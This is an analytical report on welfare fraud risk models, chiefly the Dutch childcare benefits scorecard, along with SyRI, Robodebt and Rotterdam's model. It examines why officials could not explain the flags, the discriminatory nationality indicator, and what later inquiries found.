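# Welfare fraud risk models whose flags officials could not explain

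## What a fraud flag is, and what explaining one requires

A welfare fraud flag is the output of an automated system that marks a person or a claim for a check, an investigation or a debt. Agencies use flags because they pay many more claims than their staff can read. About 583,000 Dutch households received childcare benefit in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on the use of claimants' nationality. The benefit refunds part of what parents pay for formal childcare. Toeslagen (the Benefits Office), the part of the Dutch tax administration that pays and reclaims the benefit, has to pay an advance within eight weeks, which leaves little time to check the claim first. If a later check finds a mistake, the office takes the money back. It therefore matters a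 good deal which claims officials read early, or read at all.

Four systems that made this choice, or produced debts directly, have a long public record. The Benefits Office ran a risk model on claims for childcare and housing benefit. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) let Dutch public bodies link their files and search them for signs of fraud. In Australia, Robodebt compared benefit records with tax records and raised debts where the two disagreed. The city of Rotterdam scored everyone on its welfare rolls.

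Two of the four cases involved harm to very large numbers of people. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated about 26,000 benefit recipients as deliberate fraudsters, and that about 470,000 Australians faced wrongful debts. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues), an account of how journalists analysed Rotterdam's model, describes the extent of the childcare model's role in the Dutch harm as unclear. In all four cases, officials who had to act on a flag, or answer for it, often could not say what it was based on.

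### From a claim to a decision

Childcare benefit shows the usual order of events most clearly. A parent enters an income, the hours of care and the nursery's details. The payment system calculates an amount and drafts a decision. Once a month it turns the waiting drafts into formal decisions and prepares the payments.

The risk model ran just before that monthly step. It compared each draft with past claims on a few dozen indicators, which are items of information such as the distance from home to nursery. It then produced a risk score between 0 and 1, which ranks claims or people by how closely they resemble past cases recorded as wrong or fraudulent. The score is not a finding that anything is wrong with the claim.

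Some systems use data matching instead of a score. They compare two records of the same thing, such as the income a person declared to the benefits agency and the income on their tax return, and flag differences. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, but it is a fact about the person flagged, whereas a high score reflects that person's resemblance to other people.

After the model scores claims, they are ranked, and officials check those above a cut-off. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the state secretary for finance to the Dutch parliament, explains that the number of claims sent for checking depended on how many staff were free. When few were free, caseworkers received only the claims with the very highest scores. If a claim has the eightieth-highest score of the month, an official reads it when the office has room for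 a hundred checks, but it is paid without a check when there is room for only fifty. The office's staffing that month is therefore part of the reason a claim was flagged, even though it has nothing to do with the claimant. Rotterdam also had a ceiling, and on average it sent the top 1,000 or so of its roughly 30,000 recipients for investigation each year.

A caseworker then reviews the flagged case and decides or recommends what happens to the benefit. At the Benefits Office, the caseworker might check the data without contacting anyone, telephone the parent, write to ask for documents, or invite the parent to a service counter. In Rotterdam, some reviews covered only bank statements and proof of address. Others led to home visits, where investigators went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes, according to Braun and colleagues.

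The caseworker then approves the claim, changes the amount or refuses it, and the agency sends a notice. Someone who disagrees can ask the agency to reconsider and, if that fails, go to court. But the notice covers the decision and may not mention that a flag came first. The Hague District Court (2020), which heard the case against SyRI, noted that the authorities did not separately inform people that SyRI had produced a risk report marking them as worth investigating; they had to ask. In Rotterdam, outside auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

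### Why this case, and on what ground

That sequence involves two questions, and much confusion about "explaining the algorithm" comes from treating them as one. The first is why the system picked out a case (the reason for selection). The second is which fact and legal rule the agency relies on to refuse, cut or reclaim a benefit (the ground for the decision).

In a hypothetical case, a nurse claims childcare benefit for 120 hours a month. She is single, her income is low and the nursery is 14 kilometres from her home, close to the hospital where she works. The model adds points for the distance and for her low income, and her claim is among the hundred highest-scoring that month. The caseworker sees the claim but not the score. He asks for the nursery's invoices, which show 100 hours, and he lowers the benefit because the rules cover only hours that a parent has paid for. When the nurse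 telephones, he can explain why he lowered her benefit, but not why he checked her claim rather than her neighbour's.

A data analyst might have the opposite problem. From the model's output, she could say that distance and income had raised the score, but not why the benefit should be reduced, since no rule forbids living 14 kilometres from a nursery.

To explain why the model selected the nurse, an agency would have to give the indicators that counted, the nurse's value on each, their weights and that month's cut-off. It can explain the decision itself with an invoice, a rule and a subtraction. Neither explanation can replace the other, although an agency under pressure may be tempted to offer whichever it has.

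There is a respectable case that the nurse was not owed an explanation. A tax inspector who picks returns at random owes nobody a reason beyond the random draw, and if the nurse's hours were wrong, they were wrong regardless of why the caseworker checked them. The Benefits Office's procedure fits this view. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, caseworkers knew neither the risk score nor the reason for selection, and they tested each claim against the legal requirements. One could defend this as a deliberately blind review that guards against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without testing it enough.

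The argument is weaker than it looks, because a risk model does not select claims at random and a check can harm the claimant. According to the state secretary, a check on a new claim delayed payment by one month and sometimes by several, which could put a parent in financial difficulty even if the claim was sound. Until October 2018, one of the model's indicators for childcare benefit was whether the claimant held Dutch nationality, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later judged that use unlawful and discriminatory. Even if a caseworker had handled every flagged file correctly, with a sound ground for each decision, no single file would have revealed the discrimination, because it lay entirely in how the files were selected.

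### Four ways of being unable to explain a flag

"The officials could not explain it" covers at least four situations, and they call for different remedies.

An agency may have the reasons for a flag but withhold them from its own caseworkers. The Dutch childcare benefits model is the main example. Its training produced a scorecard, a model that assigns fixed points to each value of each indicator and adds them up. Scorecards are among the easiest statistical models to interpret, and the Benefits Office could give copies to the data protection authority when the authority demanded them. But caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a given score, and the tax administration confirmed in writing that they did not know why the system had selected a case.

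SyRI is mainly an example of a secret model, one that a government understands, or says it understands, but refuses to explain to outsiders. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that at the hearing in The Hague the government declined to disclose meaningful information about how SyRI inferred possible fraud from personal data, which made it nearly impossible for people under suspicion to challenge a decision to investigate them. The officials who received a risk report were better placed than the Dutch childcare caseworkers, at least on paper, because the law required the report to contain the risk analysis, as "coherently presented data", along with the finding of increased risk. People outside the government, including the judges, could not check the model behind that finding, and the court held the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

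Other models are unreadable even to people who have the file, because they are too complex or poorly documented. Rotterdam's was both. It took in 315 variables and ran each person through 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine questions about the person's characteristics, then added up the results and scaled the total into a score. Braun and colleagues obtained the model, its source code and, through an accidental disclosure, its training data. They still had to run experiments to learn what any one characteristic did. For example, they made everyone in one copy of the data a man and everyone in another copy a woman, then compared the scores. Researchers can analyze a complex model this way, but an official cannot look at a score and say where it came from. As for documentation, the field for a person's spoken language often held the code 0, and the city admitted that it did not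 understand what the code stood for.

Robodebt differs from the other cases because its output had no valid basis for officials to explain. It was a data match followed by arithmetic, not a predictive model. The system matched benefit payments against past tax returns and, where the figures disagreed, calculated a debt by income averaging, which spread a person's total earnings evenly over the fortnights of a period regardless of what they had earned in each. If someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, while off benefits, and nothing in the second half, while on them, averaging gave A$500 for every fortnight, including the thirteen in which the person had no income and was rightly receiving a benefit. The system then treated the benefit as an overpayment.

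Anyone with a pocket calculator can follow Robodebt's calculation. The case belongs beside the three Dutch systems because it shows that simpler tools would not necessarily enable officials to explain their flags. Bouwmeester describes the algorithm as simple and blames the wrongful debts on structural errors in the method of calculation. A full and honest explanation of one of these debts would have been short, and it would have shown that an average could not establish what the person had earned in the relevant fortnights. Robodebt also raised debts automatically, so it was not limited in the same way by the kind of staff shortage that held down the number of flags in the Netherlands.

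The four situations overlap. A Dutch parent knew even less than the caseworker did, and a Rotterdam recipient faced a model that was both secret and complex. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Showing caseworkers the scorecard would have given them the reasons withheld at the Benefits Office. Publishing a model does little good if nobody can understand it, as in Rotterdam, and disclosure could not have given Robodebt's debts a basis.

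### Error is not fraud

The usual name for these systems, fraud models, is misleading. Fraud requires intent to deceive, while an error may be a misread form, a late payslip or an agency's own mistake. Two of the four systems, the childcare benefits model and Rotterdam's, learned from past cases, and both learned from error in a broad sense. The Benefits Office trained its model on examples of correct and incorrect claims. Rotterdam used the labels "yes fraud" and "no fraud", but "yes fraud" covered a range of what the city called "illegalities", including unreported changes in a person's finances or living situation. The city told the journalists that it wanted to find such changes quickly so that people would not receive "too much or too little" for too long.

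SyRI used predetermined indicators, and the law that governed it covered unlawful use of benefits and breaches of labour law as well as fraud. Robodebt was not trained on any data.

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), a letter from the state secretary to parliament, shows how broad the category of error was. Between 2014 and 2019 the model sent more than 90,000 claims and changes to claims for manual review, 28 percent of them for childcare benefit and the rest for housing benefit. Caseworkers lowered the amount in more than two thirds of these cases. They raised it in almost 6,000 others, where the claimants had asked for too little and so had not committed fraud.

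The two-thirds figure surely includes some real mistakes, but it is not a clean measure of how many the model found. In the 2021 letter, the state secretary conceded that the office wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents or the office failed to record them properly. The office also fed reviewed claims back into the model as new examples. If wrongly corrected claims were among them, the model would have learned what an incorrect claim looks like partly from claims marked incorrect because of missing or badly recorded documents.

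Writers on the scandal easily confuse the two ideas. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, an otherwise careful overview, describes the childcare model as calculating the probability that a recipient would commit fraud. The same confusion does more damage inside an agency, because a caseworker who takes a flag to mean "probable fraud" starts from a suspicion that the model could not support.

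The table sets out the four systems in the order in which they came into use.

| System | Years | Operator | Type of system | Output | What the official received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits model | 2013–2019 | Benefits Office | Scorecard trained on correct and incorrect claims | Risk score from 0 to 1; highest scores flagged | The claim, without the risk score or the reason for selection |
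| SyRI | 2014–2020 | Dutch social affairs minister, at the request of groups of public bodies | Predetermined indicators applied to linked files | Risk report | A finding of increased risk, with data from the linked files |
| Robodebt | 2015–2020 | Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency | Data match and income averaging | Debt | A debt that the system had already calculated |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | 2017–2021 | City of Rotterdam | 500 decision trees using 315 variables | Risk score from 0 to 1 | People from the top of a ranked list |

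## The Dutch childcare benefits model, 2013 to 2019: how it scored and what the caseworker saw

The Benefits Office called its system the risk classification model. It ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019 on claims for childcare benefit and, separately, for housing benefit. The office's director told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the aim was to catch errors while the office was still paying advances, so that parents would not face large repayments after the end of the year. In November 2019 the office moved its reviewers to a growing backlog of objections and complaints and stopped using the model. Management shut it down permanently in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law. That law requires a written assessment of such a system's risks. The office adopted one in March 2021, more than a year after the model last ran.

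That late document, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling*, is one of the most useful sources on the model because it lists the indicators and describes how the office handled a flagged claim. The others are the authority's report of July 2020 and two letters to parliament, from November 2021 and April 2022. Most of this information comes from the tax administration, which ran the model. Even the authority's findings on what caseworkers could see rest on the administration's written statements.

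### Training

Staff and data specialists drew up most of the candidate indicators in 2013. They tested these against claims that caseworkers had already judged correct or incorrect, and kept those that helped tell the two groups apart. Training the model also set boundaries. For example, the state secretary explained in the Ministerie van Financiën's 2021 letter that if claims contained errors more often when the nursery was far from home, the model would place a boundary at, say, 10 kilometres.

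Indicators that separated correct from incorrect claims more sharply counted more towards the score. The state secretary said, for example, that the parent's own contribution, the part of the nursery bill that the benefit does not cover, often counted heavily. Caseworkers had found more errors where this contribution was small. A small contribution is largely another sign of a low income, because people on low incomes receive the highest benefits. Some values lowered the score because they were typical of correct claims.

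The office described the model as self-learning, but analysts had to retrain it, adding newly reviewed claims to the examples. Each round changed the weights, and some indicators dropped out. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight scorecards, dated March, June, September and December 2016, August 2017, May and October 2018, and April 2019. If there were no others, the office retrained the model every quarter in 2016, then waited eight months before the next round and nine before the one after. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged in its assessment that regression models need frequent training on recent cases and that this did not always happen.

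The examples were also skewed. At first they came mainly from claims that the office had reviewed by hand for other reasons. Later they included claims selected by the model and some drawn at random. In its assessment, the ministry listed selection bias as a risk because the office investigated only high scores and had no capacity to look for errors among the low ones. If well-paid parents often overstated their hours but scored low, nobody would check their claims, their errors would never become examples, and the model would keep treating such claims as safe. Random checks are the obvious remedy, and the ministry proposed more of them in the assessment, but the model was already out of use by then.

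### From indicators to a score

Each month, the office loaded every draft decision into the model with the income, household details and childcare costs behind it. The office also added data from other files, such as the number of people registered at the claimant's address. The model looked up the points for each of the claimant's values on the scorecard and added them up to get the risk score.

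An annex to the Ministerie van Financiën's assessment lists 23 childcare indicators still in the model and about thirty more the office had switched off. Some of the 23 come close to a legal test. One is the number of hours a month the parent who works least would have to work to justify the hours of care claimed. Another marks claims where the population records show no parental link between the child and the claimant or the claimant's partner. Others have no obvious bearing on entitlement, such as how often the claimant has moved house or how many adults live at the address.

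A caseworker who knew that a high score came from the hours indicator could have started by checking the parents' working hours, but knowing that a mother had moved three times would have given him nothing to check.

The annex also seems to conflict with an answer the state secretary gave parliament. A member had asked whether the model took family ties into account, and she replied in the 2021 letter that it did not, but the annex lists an indicator for a missing parental link. She may have meant ties to other relatives. Or the office may never have used that indicator, since she warned that some indicators in the annexes were never used in practice.

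Most claims scored very low, with an average of 0.05 and more than 90 percent below 0.2. The score only ranks claims, so 0.05 does not mean a one-in-twenty chance of error.

A high score required several unfavourable indicators at once. In an analysis it sent to parliament in April 2022, the Ministerie van Financiën compared the people whom caseworkers had reviewed with everyone receiving the benefits. The two groups differed clearly on many indicators. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented in the reviewed group.

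### How many claims, and by which routes

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gave two accounts of how claims were selected for review. It said that the 100 highest-scoring claims in a month went to caseworkers. It also said that caseworkers in principle checked every claim that scored above 0.8, and then the highest-scoring claims below that level. These accounts can both be true if fewer than 100 claims a month scored above 0.8.

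According to the Ministerie van Financiën's 2022 letter, however, caseworkers reviewed about 79,000 different people between 2014 and 2019 because of the model. That total covers both childcare and housing benefit, but a hundred claims a month for each would have been only about 14,000 over the period. Roughly 25,000 of the more than 90,000 reviewed claims in the ministry's 2023 letter were for childcare benefit, or about 350 a month.

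The ministry's two totals are compatible, since one counts people and the other counts claims, and some people will have come up more than once. The figure of 100 is harder to reconcile with them. Staff gave this figure to the authority, whose inspectors visited the office in April 2019, and it probably describes practice around that time. Since the number varied with staffing, it could have been far higher in other years. By inference, 100 cannot have been the usual monthly number for childcare benefit over the whole period.

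Claims could also reach a caseworker without a high score. The office kept a list called HotHor, short for *Hoge Toeslag, Hoog Risico* (high benefit, high risk), of people whose draft decision showed a large amount and whose claim nobody had yet checked by hand. The Ministerie van Financiën's definition, "a high amount, thus a high risk", confuses how much a mistake would cost with how likely it is.

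In late 2019 the office showed an advisory committee who was on this list and who had the 1,000 highest childcare scores. People in cities, people without Dutch nationality, households with an income below €20,000 and parents without a partner were over-represented. So were families with several children in care, many hours of care and a nursery far from home. The state secretary wrote in the 2021 letter that demography explained part of this, since people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but that she could not rule out bias in the model. For HotHor, which selected people for large benefits, the size of the benefit is enough to explain much of the pattern. Under the rules, a single mother with a low income and three children in full-time care gets a large benefit.

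After the model had ranked the claims, an automated step used other lists to remove those whose review would have interfered with another procedure, such as an objection or a complaint. The source files in the Ministerie van Financiën's assessment include a list of people whose objection the office had recently decided. For housing benefit, the office also skipped refugees and foreign students whose claims another organisation had already checked. The office could therefore treat two parents with the same score differently for reasons that were not on the scorecard.

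### What reached the caseworker

Once the selection was final, the data analysts sent it to a query desk, which turned it into a work order. Another unit loaded the resulting bundle of cases into the payment system shortly before the monthly decision run. This kept the selected claims out of the run. A planning team then offered them to the caseworkers.

The same step that flagged a claim also put its payment on hold, before any caseworker had looked at it. Parents with a new claim received nothing until the review was over, while those already receiving the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for the increase. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, parents could not see the requested change in the system until a caseworker had approved it.

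The assessment also helps to explain why the reasons for a flag did not reach caseworkers. The ministry noted that the output files contained citizen service numbers, which Dutch public bodies use to identify people, and no other personal data. A risk score attached to someone's number would itself be personal data, so by the ministry's description, the scores and the points behind them stayed with the analysts and only a list of numbers was passed on.

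The tax administration, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the state secretary agree that caseworkers did not know why cases were selected. The state secretary added in a 2021 letter that they did not know the score either. All three accounts originate from the Benefits Office, and none is a caseworker's testimony, but the office had no evident reason to claim falsely that its staff did not know.

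Caseworkers knew the claim had been singled out, because otherwise it would have gone through the monthly run without manual review.

Some officials elsewhere did receive scores. The Ministerie van Financiën reported in April 2022 that the office had added scores to the assessments of a screening team, which looked into signs of abuse. That team could pass the information to fraud teams, an intensive supervision team and investigators of organised fraud in the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF). The office also used scores to choose addresses for joint inspection projects with other public bodies and in its own inquiries into cases connected with terrorist financing.

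In December 2021 the state secretary told parliament that CAF investigations within the office made no use of the model. Seventeen months earlier, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had published the opposite in a report, citing a written statement from the tax administration that CAF used the scores to see whether a tip involved many high-risk claims. The ministry's leadership evidently had trouble establishing who had used the scores.

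These officials were arguably in a worse position than the ordinary caseworkers. An investigator who already suspects a nursery may take high scores for its customers as confirmation. He cannot tell from the scores whether they reflect low incomes and long distances, which would be common among the customers of a cheap nursery on the edge of a city.

The caseworkers' ignorance also weakened the model's main safeguard, which was human review. In its assessment, the Ministerie van Financiën relied on that review to detect and, where necessary, correct any unjustified distinction the model might make between people. A caseworker could correct a wrong amount but could not see discrimination in the selection by looking at a single file.

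### Was it a black box?

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on racial profiling in the childcare benefits scandal, described the model as "a black box system that included a self-learning algorithm", largely because civil servants had no access to the information behind a score. Whether one accepts this description affects what one thinks would have prevented the problem.

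Amnesty used "black box" in two senses. Its glossary defines a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs can be viewed but whose internal workings are unknown, while its summary uses the term for systems whose inputs and workings are not visible to their users or to others. The summary's definition fits what caseworkers and parents experienced, but the glossary's does not fit the model, at least from March 2016, because the scorecards show which indicators it used and how many points each value received. An analyst with the scorecard, the claimant's data and a key to the codes could have worked out how a total score was calculated.

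The analysts were expected to read the cards. The quality checks in the Ministerie van Financiën's assessment include confirming that the selected indicators, their groupings and their points are plausible, and looking for unexplained differences from the previous version of the model. In November 2020, nine analysts and four administrators or developers had access to the model's data area. The people who could explain a score and those who had to deal with the parent worked in different teams, and the office sent no explanation from one team to the other.

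The office chose to organise the work that way and could have done otherwise. It later designed a successor model on the principle that caseworkers would know why a claim had been selected.

Amnesty International also wrote that the algorithm learned "independently and autonomously" and changed how it worked without explicit programming. The changes were indeed not explicitly programmed, since nobody set the weights by hand. But employees chose which indicators the model could use, supplied the examples and ran each round of training. The changes took effect in batches that the office could inspect.

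Amnesty called on the Dutch government to stop using black box systems in high-risk areas such as the detection of social security fraud. If such a ban covered only models too complex to understand, the Benefits Office could have kept this one, and its caseworkers still would not have been able to explain its flags.

Amnesty's description still has some merit. The Ministerie van Financiën conceded that the model's logic could be complex and that the score for each indicator was "not always explainable". It listed this as a risk because a citizen might ask for the data held about them and not understand why the office had marked their claim as high risk. It rated the likelihood at 2 out of 5 and the impact at 3. The remedy was privacy training for the analysts, plus new procedures and checklists. Regression can produce points that are easy to read but hard to justify. For example, a scorecard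 may show that people with two children in care get more points than people with three, without showing why.

The ministry also wanted to limit what parents could learn. It argued that revealing the model would make effective supervision impossible, though it accepted that people could receive information without all the details. When parliament asked for the model in 2021, the state secretary replied by letter that it was an IT application that nobody could turn into readable documents at the press of a button. She sent more than seventy documents instead. Her answer may be accurate for the software as a whole, but it makes the model sound less readable than it was, since the data protection authority already had eight scorecards.

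The description "black box" fits the early years rather better. When the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tried to establish how long nationality had been an indicator, it found that the office had not documented the training rounds before March 2016. The tax administration said nationality had been an indicator since 2013, but the authority could confirm this only from March 2016. There is therefore no record of what the model had learned for almost three years of monthly runs, and even the analysts would be unable to show from the documentation why a particular claim had scored high in, say, the autumn of 2014.

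The ministry could later count the people whom caseworkers had reviewed from 2014 onwards, but the reasons for their selection did not survive. The state secretary warned that even the documents she sent might be incomplete, because most were working papers that the office had never put in its central archives. Some of the labels are also puzzling. In the annex to the Ministerie van Financiën's assessment, an indicator labelled "age at birth" is described as the claimant's age at the time of the application.

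### Nationality and the age of a citizen number

The nationality indicator recorded only whether a person had Dutch nationality. Someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch, while anyone without Dutch nationality counted as non-Dutch, whether they were Swedish or Syrian.

The state secretary gave two reasons for the nationality indicator in the 2021 letter. One was the "Bulgarian fraud", which was in the news when the office built the model. A criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The other was that, in the experience of staff, applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. Although the indicator was included partly because of organised crime, the model predicted ordinary errors, and the indicator raised the scores of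 people who might have needed help with a form.

It also did not test entitlement. A foreigner's right to childcare benefit depends on lawful residence, which for citizens of other EU countries means registration with a Dutch municipality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no indicator for either. A French citizen entitled to the benefit got the same points on this line as someone with no right to be in the country.

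In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator and, after hearing the Benefits Office's explanation, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effects. In July 2017 the tax administration told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality as a criterion to select these claimants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the Benefits Office said that the earlier statements had been wrong or incomplete.

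The authority printed an extract from the scorecard of May 2018. For nationality, it gives 8 points to the value 1 and to cases where nationality was missing or unknown, and −1 point to the value 0. The extract does not explain the codes, but the annex to the Ministerie van Financiën's assessment defines 1 as Dutch and 0 as non-Dutch. If the codes were the same in 2018, a Dutch claimant received nine points more than a non-Dutch one. Yet the director had told the authority that not being Dutch increased the risk of an incorrect claim.

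The two statements are compatible if more points meant a lower risk, as is common in lenders' credit scorecards. But neither the extract nor the annex shows how the office converted points into a score between 0 and 1. The director's statement makes clear the direction of the effect but not its size.

Officials repeatedly stressed that nationality alone could never lead to a check. That is true of any indicator in a model that adds up points, but a single indicator could still decide whether a claimant near the cut-off was selected. The Ministerie van Financiën argued in 2022 that a selected claimant would probably have remained in the highest-risk group if one characteristic had been different, because the selected group stood out on so many. This argument relies on group averages, which cannot show whether nationality made the difference for a particular person. To find out how many people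 this affected, the office would have had to rescore every selected claim as if the claimant were Dutch and count those that fell below the cut-off.

The indicator's effect weakened over the years as the model received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. The state secretary suggested that clearer information on the website, including in other languages, might have helped. In October 2018 the office removed the indicator from the childcare model because it no longer improved the predictions. It still had a little predictive value in the housing benefit model and stayed there until after April 2019. The retraining procedure would have kept this discriminatory indicator in the childcare model for as long as it improved the predictions.

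A second indicator, "age of citizen number", overlapped with the nationality indicator. It measured how long before the requested start of the benefit the claimant had received a citizen service number. People born in the Netherlands get one as babies, so an adult whose number is three years old has almost certainly come from abroad. According to the annex to the Ministerie van Financiën's assessment, the indicator's purpose was "to determine how long someone has already been in the Netherlands". It could also affect people whom the nationality indicator treated as Dutch, such as a recent immigrant who had already become a citizen.

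Parliament had received that annex in November 2021, but the covering letter discussed only the nationality indicator. The Ministerie van Financiën drew attention to the link between the citizen number and nationality in April 2022, and informed the data protection authority the day before it wrote to parliament. The annex still lists the age of the citizen number as an indicator in use, more than two years after the office had dropped nationality from the childcare scorecard. The model no longer scored on nationality, but the office still loaded the nationality data when it prepared the data and planned to remove them in the second quarter of 2021.

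## How Dutch officials acted on the flags, and what inquiries found

The Benefits Office usually wrote to parents whose claims the model had selected, asking for documents. The fullest record of what happened next is the office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Caseworkers who had never handled the model's cases reviewed 2,400 old files, half selected by the model and half by other kinds of check. Two professors validated the design and results.

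The sample held equal numbers of files from six groups: those where the benefit was stopped, cut by at least 45 percent, cut by less, left unchanged, or raised, and those of parents whom the government has since recognised as victims of the scandal. Because of that mix, the percentages may differ from the true figures for everyone the model selected.

### From a letter to a debt

Of the 600 childcare files the model selected, 448 contained a letter asking for documents. The reviewers judged that all but seven of these letters made clear what the parent had to send. They did not record whether any letter mentioned a suspicion. The letters could hardly have explained why the model selected a file, since the caseworkers who sent them did not know.

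In 221 cases the parent did not reply or sent only some of the papers. The law required the office to send a reminder then, and allowed it to stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. The office sent a reminder in 71 of these cases. For some kinds of check, staff used a "stop-reminder letter", which ended the benefit and reminded the parent at the same time. The office no longer uses this letter.

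The pattern is clearest in the 100 childcare files where the model had selected the claim and the caseworker stopped the benefit. The office had asked for documents in 92 of them, received no complete reply in 88, and sent six reminders. Most of these stoppages therefore came after documents were missing. It is unknown whether anything else was wrong with the claims, because the reviewers recorded the steps taken but did not reassess the cases.

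"No complete reply" could mean that the parent ignored the letter, that the nursery had not supplied an invoice, or that the office had mislaid or misfiled what the parent sent. The last explanation is plausible because the state secretary admitted in 2021 that the office had not always recorded documents properly, but the reviewers did not count such cases. In the same 100 files, 30 parents objected or asked for a revision, and the office granted 21 of these requests. Most people never challenged a decision, and the roughly 93,000 claims that the model selected for both benefits led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals.

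The size of the debt depended on how the office read the law. Until the end of 2019 it applied the rules strictly, as the Ministry of Finance acknowledged in its letter of April 2022. A caseworker could stop childcare benefit and reclaim it when some information was missing, or when the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading until October 2019.

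Suppose a nursery charges €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €11,000, and the parent pays €900 of the remaining €1,000. Under the strict reading, the office could reclaim the whole €11,000 because of the missing €100. If it had instead reduced the benefit in proportion to what the nursery received, she would have had to repay about €92.

The office attached the label "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet of grove schuld*) to people it suspected of deliberately giving false information or leaving information out, and it could then refuse them a personal payment plan. In some periods, it applied the label to anyone whose benefit debt was above a certain amount. Of the 26,054 childcare claims that the model selected, 3,085 (almost 12 percent) ended with the label, compared with less than 1 percent for housing benefit. The higher figure for childcare may partly reflect larger debts, and some labels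 may have come from a different check on the same person.

### Looking for any defect

Caseworkers did not know why a claim had been selected, they tested claims against the legal requirements, and a missing paper was enough to stop the benefit. These facts are documented, but it is an inference, though a natural one, that caseworkers therefore looked for any defect they could find. A caseworker who knows only that something may be wrong cannot settle the matter with any single document, so he has to ask for more, and each request is another chance for something to be missing.

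The high share of claims that caseworkers cut or stopped fits this account. It was 60 to 70 percent for both housing and childcare benefits, although their rules differ. But a model that was good at finding incorrect claims would also have produced a high share. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), an external study for the ministry, leans towards this second explanation. It states that the office spared more than 60,000 people a later repayment by lowering their benefit early. That is true only if the reductions were right, and the successful objections show that some were not. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know how often the same caseworkers, under the same strict rules, cut claims drawn at random.

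Nationality may also have influenced the manual review. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that caseworkers looked up the claimant's nationality in the payment system when they reviewed a selected claim, because it helps determine whether a foreigner is lawfully resident. The office's later reviewers found no reference to nationality in any of the 2,400 files, and the office inferred that nationality had played no part in the manual review. The files cannot support that conclusion, because a caseworker who was stricter with a foreign claimant would have had no reason to write it down.

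Caseworkers could also flag a person themselves by marking them for "deviating treatment" (*afwijkend behandelen*), which sent every new claim or change straight to manual review, whatever the model's score. This was partly meant to stop people from undoing the outcome of a check by re-entering their old figures. Caseworkers used the mark in 233 of the 600 childcare files selected by the model, including 91 of the 100 in which they had stopped the benefit. The instructions did not make clear when to use it. The reviewers checked 184 of the marked files for a written reason and found one in 177. An official who reopened such a file could read why a colleague had marked it, but not why the model had selected it.

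### Parents caught through their childcare agency

Many parents came under suspicion because of the childcare provider they used. From 2013 the tax administration's Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) looked for people who organised fraud for others, and in childcare it mostly investigated nurseries and agencies that placed children with childminders. Investigations by the Benefits Office's own supervision and fraud teams also came to be labelled CAF. PwC received documents on 142 such cases from 2013 to 2019.

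According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a case could begin when the police, a municipal health service or another part of the tax administration reported that a childminder's hours did not add up, or that someone had logged in for many different parents from one internet address. Staff then pulled data on all the parents involved, including their nationalities, and summarised the results in a document called a quick scan. Officials met every two weeks to decide what to do next, such as asking parents for their contracts. They had no fixed policy for this choice and relied mainly on experience. They did not keep minutes until 2018.

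There was a reason for selecting these parents, but it was someone else's conduct. A mother who had paid every invoice could still have her benefit investigated because an agency's paperwork looked suspicious.

In at least two cases, scrutiny extended far beyond one agency's customers. In one of them, called Arena, the office requested data in January 2014 on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had claimed a benefit since the start of 2013. The list included 6,047 people who had claimed childcare benefit. The signal that led to the request was about false deductions for charitable gifts in 120 to 150 income tax returns, sent from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. By the time the authority asked, the tax administration no longer had any documents about the signal.

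Other records were also missing. In July 2013 an official had ordered a monthly list of claims by nationality, to spot sudden increases. He later deleted all his searches, citing data protection rules, so the authority could not establish whether he had received the lists every month or how he had used them. One result survived in a colleague's own files.

The third route was a register, the Fraudesignaleringsvoorziening (FSV), in which the tax administration recorded signs of possible fraud. The administration shut FSV down in February 2020 after finding that the register broke data protection rules. Selection by the model seldom led to an entry. The Benefits Office registered the claimant in FSV within a year of the check in 28 of the 1,200 files selected by the model, and in 34 of the 1,200 comparison files. The harm done by FSV is therefore largely separate from the model. The data protection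 authority conducted its own investigation of the register and fined the finance minister €3.7 million over it in April 2022.

### Where the risk scores went

The screening team linked the model to the CAF investigations, because it received risk scores and helped decide whether to open a CAF case. The Ministerie van Financiën had earlier denied this. When it withdrew the denial in April 2022, after questions from journalists, the state secretary ordered an external study of how widely the scores had been shared and how that had affected citizens.

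PwC received the commission in October 2022 and reported in May 2023. Its researchers read about 2,000 documents, spoke to more than 50 employees and used searches of 46 shared mailboxes. They found that the screening team had used risk scores in 41 of the 79 quick scans the office supplied, covering more than 9,000 people. In three of them, involving 139 people, the scores contributed to the decision to investigate. Two other case orders listed the scores as a reason for starting.

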